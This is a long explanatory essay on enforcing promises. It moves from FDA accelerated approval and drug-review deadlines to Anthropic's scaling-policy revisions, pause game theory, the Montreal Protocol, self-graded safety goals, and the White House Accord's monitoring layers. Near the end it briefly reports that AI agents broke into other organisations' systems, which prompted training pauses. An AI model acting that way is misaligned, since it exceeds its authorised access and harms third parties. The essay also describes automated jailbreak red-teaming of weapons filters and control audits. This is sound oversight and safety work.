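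The FDA's advisers voted nine to seven that October to pursue withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed it a year later, and the manufacturer used its right to a hearing and argued that the second trial had enrolled women at much lower risk. This was a serious point, since only about 22 percent of that trial's placebo group had delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent in the first trial. But the difference in risk could at most explain why the second trial had missed a benefit, and was not evidence that there was one.

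At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted fourteen to one for withdrawal. The FDA ended the approval on 6 April 2023, about four years after the trial's failure became known. The company had kept its promise by running the trial, and the result met the condition for withdrawal, but the drug stayed on sale until officials completed a long procedure to remove it. Under the 1962 rule, the manufacturer would have had to wait for the FDA before selling the drug, but here it could keep selling while the FDA worked through its objections.

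### The 2022 powers

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over accelerated approval in December 2022. The agency may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants the approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue a trial diligently is an offence. The FDA can also withdraw approval through a shorter procedure, which replaces the formal hearing with written objections, a meeting with the commissioner and public comment.

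The first of these powers lets the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval. The FDA had already recommended this, but Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval* explains that the advice was not legally binding. It also reports that cancer drugs reached full approval nearly two years earlier when their trials were already running. Richard Pazdur, who then led the FDA's work on cancer drugs, was most worried about poorly funded companies that wanted to get a "foot in the door" with a small study. Well-funded companies can afford to start early and finish quickly, so an early start may not account for the whole two years. The new power would not have sped up Makena's trial, which had started in time, but the shorter withdrawal procedure might have.

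Results since then are hard to interpret. In September 2024 companies were behind schedule on 17 percent of open confirmatory trials, half the share that the Inspector General had found two years earlier. But the Inspector General counted drug applications, whereas the FDA counts individual studies. The FDA also warns that comparing open studies from year to year can mislead, because new ones keep joining the total. Results for cancer drugs alone are less encouraging. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of the 67 drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States, or 27 percent, had passed their deadlines.

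The official figures cover only the first 21 months of the new powers, and the FDA did not publish them until April 2026. Deshmukh and colleagues studied 177 follow-up requirements from 2012 to 2021 and found that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", as quoted by HCPLive. RAPS reported that the researchers thought it was too early to say whether the reforms would be enough.

### Deadlines for the regulator

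The FDA also has deadlines to meet. Since 1992 drug companies have funded much of the agency's reviewing through fees, which now exceed $4 million for a major application. In return the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry and reports on its results. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the current agreement runs until September 2027.

When researchers examined the system in 2008, the FDA was aiming to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The target was a goal rather than a legal requirement, but funding was at stake, and an agency that kept missing it would have had a hard time at the next renewal.

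The FDA can meet the target by either approving or refusing a drug. But a reviewer who still has doubts as the date approaches may find it easier to approve the drug than to defend a refusal. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter tested for this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines once the fee system began. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

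In the original figures, the odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline group. The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's strongest label warning, were 4.4 times as high. Serious safety problems are rare, so the estimates were imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals.

The FDA immediately said that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are an unusual group, and their safety record may be a poor guide to what extra time would have achieved.

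Carpenter corrected the study that summer. He accepted mistakes that the FDA had identified, but said that the agency's own records also contained errors and that his conclusion stood. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the others. That is about 13 drugs, rather than the four or five expected at the lower rate. Reclassifying a few of them would change the result considerably, so the disagreement over records mattered.

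Reviewers may also take until the deadline on difficult drugs and approve easy ones early. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more safety problems even if nobody had hurried. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three new colleagues, found the same pattern with more data and a wider range of safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees also suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. This makes it more likely that the deadlines themselves cause safety problems, though no one has been able to settle the question by assigning deadlines at random.

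Both sides accept that the bunching occurred, since Throckmorton's objection depended on it. From October 2012, a new fee agreement gave reviewers about two more months on drugs with new active ingredients by starting the ten-month clock after a 60-day check of the application.

### What enforcement bought and what it cost

Studies ordered by the FDA have produced useful knowledge. According to the Inspector General's 2016 report, 58 of the 108 requirements that companies fulfilled in fiscal year 2014 led the FDA to ask for some action, most often new safety information on the drug's label. Companies would probably not have done much of this work unprompted. *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) describes research showing that companies rarely run further trials on a drug's original use without a requirement or commitment to do so. A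 written promise, a deadline and yearly follow-up seem to matter. It is unknown whether the threat of a fine adds anything, because the FDA had not imposed one.

The 1962 approval requirement is the strongest piece of enforcement, and it has also had the most serious drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without making the average drug any better. Other researchers attributed part of the fall to a slowdown that also affected countries without such a law. But even supporters of the requirement accept that it makes patients wait longer for new drugs, and those who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to count than those harmed by a bad one. Accelerated approval and the review goals both exist because the FDA came under pressure to shorten the wait.

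Under accelerated approval, the promise of a later trial makes it easier to approve a drug on weak evidence. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 drugs given accelerated approval and found that the FDA had approved three of them despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of the three are now off the market, and the third still has a delayed trial.

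By August 2025, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 uses of cancer drugs approved this way. For the 23 that had relied on trials without a comparison group, withdrawal took five years on average and more than ten in the slowest case. About three times as many uses have gone on to full approval, and patients got those drugs years sooner than the ordinary approval process would have allowed.

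## Can one company bind itself when its rivals are not bound? Anthropic's pause commitment

The FDA's rules cover every company that sells drugs in the United States, so a company that pays for an extra trial knows the agency can order its rivals to run one too. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful AI models if its safeguards fell behind, but no law required its competitors to do the same. It withdrew the promise 29 months later, mainly on the grounds that one company should not hold back alone.

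### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. It put its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

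Anthropic committed in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them. If a test suggested that a model was nearing the next level and the security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, staff would lock down the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

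Anthropic left itself almost no scope to use rivals' conduct as an excuse for loosening its rules. It could imagine loosening them only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

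### How the promise loosened

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But GovAI traces a much broader escape clause to this second version. The clause appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in a footnote to a sentence about how the company may amend the policy. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

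Under the new clause, an ordinary competitor's actions could release Anthropic from its duties, whereas previously this had required something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. The clause did not require Anthropic to consult governments before lowering its safeguards.

Anthropic had also had trouble meeting some smaller commitments. In an October 2024 review, kept in its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to show the sixfold safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

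The first policy had also promised to define ASL-4 before Anthropic trained any ASL-3 model, so that the company would always know what the next trigger was. Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. The new deadline came much later, when a demanding standard would be most expensive for the company to write.

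In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, the one time the policy required a move to a higher level. In the same month it narrowed the security standard, so that the company no longer had to protect model weights against skilled employees with access to them. Anthropic argued that a would-be bomb-maker was more likely to get help by tricking the model than through a stolen copy. The argument is reasonable, but a company that can change a standard just before it has to meet it has less need to pause. Anthropic never had to use the policy's fallback measures, which applied if the protections were not ready. Executives could have approved equivalent temporary measures. Failing that, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause the training of any model at least as capable.

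### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse the model, which would probably require security strong enough to resist government hackers. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

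What remains of the pause commitment is in an appendix and applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will do the same, delaying if necessary. Anthropic kept this appendix in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

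| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How rivals' conduct could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fell behind | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Whenever its safeguards fell behind | Anthropic might lower its standard if another developer crossed a threshold unprotected |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only in the cases listed in the appendix | Anthropic raises its standard if it has a clear lead or if all close rivals have strong protections |

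Under Version 3.0, Anthropic therefore begins with a lower standard and raises it if others behave well, instead of beginning with a high standard and lowering it if others behave badly. Existing protections did not change, and Anthropic made clear in April that it remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did so in November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up.

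The old and new rules differ most when Anthropic is slightly ahead. Suppose it reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards and its nearest rival is three months behind. Under version 2.2 it had to stop, but it could invoke the escape clause once the rival was about to cross the same threshold unprotected, so it would have lost roughly its three-month lead. Under version 3.0 it doesn't have to stop, because a three-month lead probably wouldn't count as clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Zvi objected to this change, which lets Anthropic be the first to cross the threshold without adequate safeguards, more than to the idea of an exit.

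### The argument from competition

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If one pauses while others train and release models with weak protections, it says, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that this had not yet happened. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

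Anthropic (2026) added that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which found that the strongest level of security, meant to stop the most capable governments, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Kaplan's claim is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival already sells an unguarded model that can teach a novice to make a weapon, Anthropic prevents little harm by withholding an equally capable one. But a company can also lose control of its own model, and that risk adds to the risk from its rivals. Suppose four companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this way. The total risk is about 3.9 percent, and it falls to about 3.0 percent if one company pauses while the others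 carry on as before. The pause would fail to reduce the total only if it raised each of the others' chances to about 1.3 percent or more. That could happen if a careless company took the lead, or if the others relied on the paused company's safety research. Anthropic asserts that something like this would happen, but it has not estimated the size of the effect.

Karnofsky answered two further objections in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought a pause would alert governments to the danger, as some people hoped, only if the evidence was convincing. Companies may spend a long time unsure whether their models are dangerous, so he thought an early pause would look like a false alarm and help rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also argued that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, since a company that has stopped and fallen behind has little to offer.

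Others asked why Anthropic didn't keep the old rule and use the escape clause if necessary. Karnofsky replied that staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and that dropping the rule at the last moment would teach other developers that they could scrap safety promises once they became inconvenient. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He still thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and has privately written down what they might be, but he has little confidence that anyone can turn them into a rule in advance.

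### When a conditional promise is enough

Whether a promise to pause can work depends on what rivals want. Suppose two leading developers, Company A and Company B, must each choose whether to pause. The numbers below represent everything each company cares about, including safety, and higher is better. The first number in each pair is Company A's and the second is Company B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
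|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies most want everyone to pause, but neither wants to pause alone. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p to A on average, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want a pause can therefore still race if neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

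A conditional promise solves this problem. Suppose A announces that it will pause if B does, and restart if B restarts. B now gets 4 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it pauses. B can also believe the promise, because once B has paused, A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. This requires no punishment, but each company must be able to see what the other is doing.

An unconditional promise would work here too, since B would rather join a pause (4) than exploit it (3). But A may have misjudged B. If B prefers to exploit a pause, A gets 0 for as long as it keeps an unconditional promise, whereas under a conditional one it loses out only until it notices. This is a good reason to prefer the 2024 escape clause to the 2023 policy, but it doesn't require giving up the promise altogether.

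### When promises need enforcement

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by continuing whatever its rival does.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, though a joint pause would give each of them 3. A conditional promise fails because of time inconsistency. A wants B to believe that A will match a pause, but once B has paused, A gains by continuing.

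Both companies could rationally sign an agreement that a third party enforces. As with the operator's fine, the deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Here each company keeps its word if that product is above 1.

Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes keep to a pause without an inspector. A company that cheats gains 1 until its rival notices and restarts, then loses 2 in every later period because both are racing. But if a lead of a few months would settle the contest for good, the threat of later losses would not deter cheating. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have particular reason to doubt that companies could police each other this way.

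Karnofsky said he did not think today's situation fitted the prisoner's dilemma, because some unnamed companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one company "as an opportunity rather than a warning". That alone doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, since companies in that game also exploit a rival that pauses by itself. But the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma if these companies also prefer racing to a joint pause, perhaps because a freeze would keep them behind the leaders.

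Suppose such a company values a joint pause at 1, a race at 2 and continuing alone at 4. It would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement, because it prefers the race that would happen without one to a joint pause. If everyone else has paused, it will join them only if the penalty for staying out is more than 3. Companies that want to pause cannot impose a penalty that large by setting an example, but governments might be able to.

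### How the Montreal Protocol matched its promises

Governments faced a similar problem with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. A country that gave them up alone would have burdened its own industry while others went on producing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with this by requiring no cuts until at least eleven governments, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The treaty met both conditions and took effect on 1 January 1989.

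The treaty also made staying out expensive. Within a year of that date, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and the treaty provided for later bans on products containing them. An outsider could keep trading if the members found it was obeying the limits. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a trade penalty greater than 1 would make joining the better choice. Developing countries, which used little of the chemicals, got ten extra years to comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

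Anthropic's appendix resembles the treaty in making one party's restraint depend on others', but its conditions are much harder to meet. The treaty needed ratifications covering two-thirds of consumption, so a few holdouts could not block it. Anthropic will match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that every rival with the most powerful models is well protected, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. Anyone could check whether the treaty's conditions were met by adding up the ratifications and consumption figures, whereas Anthropic decides for itself whether its own conditions hold. Karnofsky thought that the appendix had little upside or downside as written, and that a real solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

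AI would be harder to cover than CFCs, because governments could count tonnes of chemicals crossing a border and manufacturers could develop substitutes. There is no comparable way to measure a model's abilities, and a country that believes AI will decide future wars may accept a large trade penalty to keep developing it. The large computing centres used for training are easier to find and count, so a scheme might track those instead, and non-members could lose access to chips or to members' markets. Companies can't set up such a scheme themselves, because they have no power over imports and competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

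### What people had relied on

Many critics of version 3.0 accepted at least part of the argument from competition but were angry about what employees had said earlier. Habryka recalled employees telling him that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers, and that it was ready to pause if it couldn't. When another critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Anthropic had written in 2023 that it expected its ASL-3 promises to be "difficult, binding constraints".

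Defenders point out that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it. Hubinger later said he had claimed only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas thought the quotation was a poor example, but conceded that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also held Anthropic responsible for the impression that it was binding itself.

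People had made decisions based on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought earlier talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. Ruben Bloom said employees had told him in 2022 that Anthropic was committed to not advancing the frontier, and Zvi had the same impression. Anthropic now competes at the frontier, and Zvi faulted it for never correcting people who relied on that belief.

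In the 2023 text, Anthropic reserved the right to make changes but said to expect mostly incremental ones, such as a new safety level. An unusually careful reader could have predicted that Anthropic might drop the pause commitment, but an ordinary reader would have taken it as a firm promise with an exception for emergencies. Anthropic benefited from the ordinary reading and had good reason to know it was common.

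The damage extends beyond the people who feel misled, because even in the assurance game a conditional promise works only if the other side believes it. Zvi argued that the reversal made future trust harder to build, both between AI companies and with governments. If Anthropic one day offers to pause provided its rivals do, those rivals can cite the February 2026 reversal as a reason to doubt the offer. However, Anthropic announced the change before it was obliged to pause, which even Zvi thought was much better than breaking the rule quietly.

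Other companies may also copy the retreat. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Anthropic has endorsed the argument from competition, which gives them a respectable reason to weaken their own. Karnofsky expected little harm from this, since he thought no leading company would pause alone for long, whatever it had promised. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies, was less pessimistic. It argued that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if protections weren't ready in time, though it added that voluntary promises could not replace regulation.

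### Why GovAI's researchers changed their minds

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI reacted "rather negative[ly]" at first, mostly because of the loss of the pause commitment. They thought the commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report admitting that the risk is unacceptable while justifying the release would not have the same effect. They concluded the change made Anthropic more likely to release dangerously risky models. But they were less worried than some other critics, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

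After closer study they became more positive, and compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow.

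The replacements did much to persuade them. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company decided to proceed, and they cover some models that it uses only internally, which can be dangerous even before release. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that did this in a structured way. The Roadmap set concrete goals that outsiders could track, whereas the old policy had left its higher safety levels largely undefined. Anthropic has since met some of these goals and rescheduled others.

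They still had three criticisms. They wrote that, by Anthropic's own logic, a company that thinks only collective action will work should campaign harder for strong regulation. Anthropic could also have promised to do more alone, such as setting minimum staffing for its safety goals, with little harm to its competitive position. And it still assessed its own work. Anthropic has since acted on two of these points. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

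Williams and Freund's verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond. Their three courses of action also omit a fourth, which is to keep the promise and make it properly conditional. Anthropic could have named the companies whose restraint it required, the evidence it would accept and a reviewer to judge that evidence. Karnofsky would object that one can't know much about rivals' models or safeguards, but this is an argument for inspection and doesn't show that rivals would refuse to take part.

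### What would settle the question

The easiest way to test companies' preferences is a public offer. Anthropic, or any other leading developer, could publish a conditional pause with a trigger, a list of companies that must join and an independent inspector. Companies that want a joint pause but fear being alone should accept readily. Those in a prisoner's dilemma should accept only if the inspector can impose a penalty, and those that see a pause as an opportunity should refuse or stall. The answers would be imperfect evidence, since a company might sign for the publicity, but rejecting an offer with good inspection would reveal a good deal about a company's preferences.

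Behaviour after a real pause would be better evidence. Karnofsky would be right about rivals if they sped up their releases and hired away the paused company's staff, and too pessimistic if they slowed down or governments started to act. Researchers would need to compare release schedules before and after the pause, allowing for products that rivals had already planned. They would also need to know how far ahead the company was, because a two-month pause by a company with a six-month lead would be a weak test.

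A company that says it would stop if its competitors had to stop too should support a law that requires every company to stop, and should accept inspectors in its own offices. If it lobbies against such a law, or asks for exemptions only it could use, competition was not its main reason for continuing.

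## Who checks the result? Evidence from AI goals, pledges and laws

A company that makes an AI safety promise usually decides for itself whether it has kept it, because no outside body has the kind of authority over most of these promises that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over restarting a reactor. Karnofsky and others who favour published goals think this can work, because employees, critics and competitors can compare each result with what the company said it would do. Sceptics such as Habryka expect a company that grades itself to redefine any promise it can't keep.

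If publicity keeps companies honest, they will report missed goals as missed and keep setting hard ones. Otherwise, they will postpone deadlines, rate their results too generously, and drop hard goals around the time they fall due.

### Eight months of the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on 19 February 2026. It keeps a public log and an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), which has the earlier wording of closed goals. The table covers the record up to 19 October, when the company last revised the list.

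| Goal | First target date | Changes | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met (log entry of 2 April) |
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Prototype of key workflows under extreme security, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
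| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Met (log entry of 8 July) |
| Prototype that ties a model's output to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Met |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | One duty reworded in July | Retired on 19 October |
| Automated red-teaming that matches the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October |
| Policy proposal on evaluators inside companies | 15 December 2026 | Added in October | Open |
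| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Central, AI-monitored records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added in October | Open |
| Security upgrade across the company | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |

Anthropic has closed seven goals, judging that it met six and retiring the other. Three of the six required only a decision or a document, and the company had said it was highly confident of starting the security projects and finishing the data report. Goals like these are hard to miss, and the pace framework, due in January, is even harder to miss because Anthropic can meet that goal by publishing an explanation of why it decided not to propose anything.

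The red-teaming goal, which involved attacking the company's own safeguards to find their weak points, was harder. Anthropic already paid outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and it set out to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all of them together. It was only moderately confident of success. The system it built attacked three generations of the company's biological-weapons filters on eight questions from the bounties, which gave 24 comparisons with the best human submissions. It matched the best submission in one and beat it in the other 23. Each attempt took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal met 87 days early.

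This is the Roadmap's best evidence for Karnofsky's side, since the target was difficult and the result includes numbers. But Anthropic chose the comparison, ran it and judged that its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", the standard it had set. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison covered only biological ones. The company plans to publish a fuller account, which outside researchers could check.

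When Anthropic postponed the security prototype in May, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built working prototypes, although phase 1 required only an inventory of components and an early analysis of costs and timelines. It also planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. The goal may therefore have led the company to continue some work it would otherwise have dropped. Anthropic acknowledged the gap in physical security in its log, but its archive lists the goal only as "Completed".

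Sceptics will find more support in the alignment goal. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's published account of how it wants its models to behave. The company promised to keep the public text current, check samples of its training data against it, and thoroughly red-team its own arguments that its models are safe. The original wording gave Anthropic 90 days to update the public text after a relevant internal change. In July, Anthropic moved the start of the 90 days later, to when it deploys a model trained on the new version, and called this a clarification.

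Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it fell due. It reported that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended", and that it had stopped routine checks of the training data because they had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. Anthropic never marked the goal as missed. It has set no dated alignment goal in its place, though it says it is thinking about which goals would work best. Stopping the checks may have been a sensible use of staff, and a company hiding a failure would be unlikely to publish the shortfall.

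So far both predictions have come partly true. Anthropic reports bad news in some detail in its log, and its summary labels are more favorable than the details.

### Who could correct the grades

Nobody outside Anthropic has to grade the Roadmap. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that Anthropic published a Roadmap without judging whether its goals were good. Each Risk Report must discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap, so someone reviewing a Risk Report could also criticise Anthropic's grading. But even for the most capable models, outside review of the report is compulsory only if the published version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Otherwise, Anthropic and the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether to have one.

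Employees are better placed to notice a false grade because all full-time staff can read the unredacted Roadmap. In its policy, the company also promises to protect people who report breaches. But many employees presumably own shares in the company, which went public in November, and this gives them a reason to keep quiet.

Outside experts have so far published more about Anthropic's models than about its goals. Zvi reports that METR questioned the methods behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. METR also studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, which let it make an estimate that outsiders could not have made from published documents. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an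 Associated Press story published by WPXI.

Anthropic has since gone further by letting evaluators work inside the company. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says that METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture have "employee-like access". OpenAI made a similar commitment. Zvi called the idea excellent but thought neither company had fully delivered it, because full access would expose trade secrets. If he is right, the companies still decide how much their evaluators see.

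### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI leaders jointly promised outside checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

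The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
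- a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord he signed with six AI companies "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force or penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary.

On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the accord is low on obligation, fairly low on precision, and weak on delegation to outsiders. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can pick its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the directors could fix the problem, as they should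 under the accord, or hire a more lenient auditor.

It is still more than the chemical industry asked for in 1989, when members of its Responsible Care program graded themselves and nobody checked. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. King and Lenox's research suggests that the threat of legislation will matter more than the meetings.

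Government officials also check models, but the public can't see how. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for federal reviewers to examine the most advanced models. In a September letter, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. Even if the reviewers are excellent, critics can't compare their work with the companies' own accounts while the process is confidential.

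### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment before starting it. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if progress by January was not good enough. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, because the surviving pause commitment covers only the situations in the appendix on competitors.

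Anthropic also restricted models it had already trained. It said it paused general releases because its misuse filters were not yet good enough, a conclusion it reached in the same autumn that it became much better at finding holes in them. It limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, except for alignment and security work.

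Other pauses came earlier in the year. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Amodei has also said that Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release between February and June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

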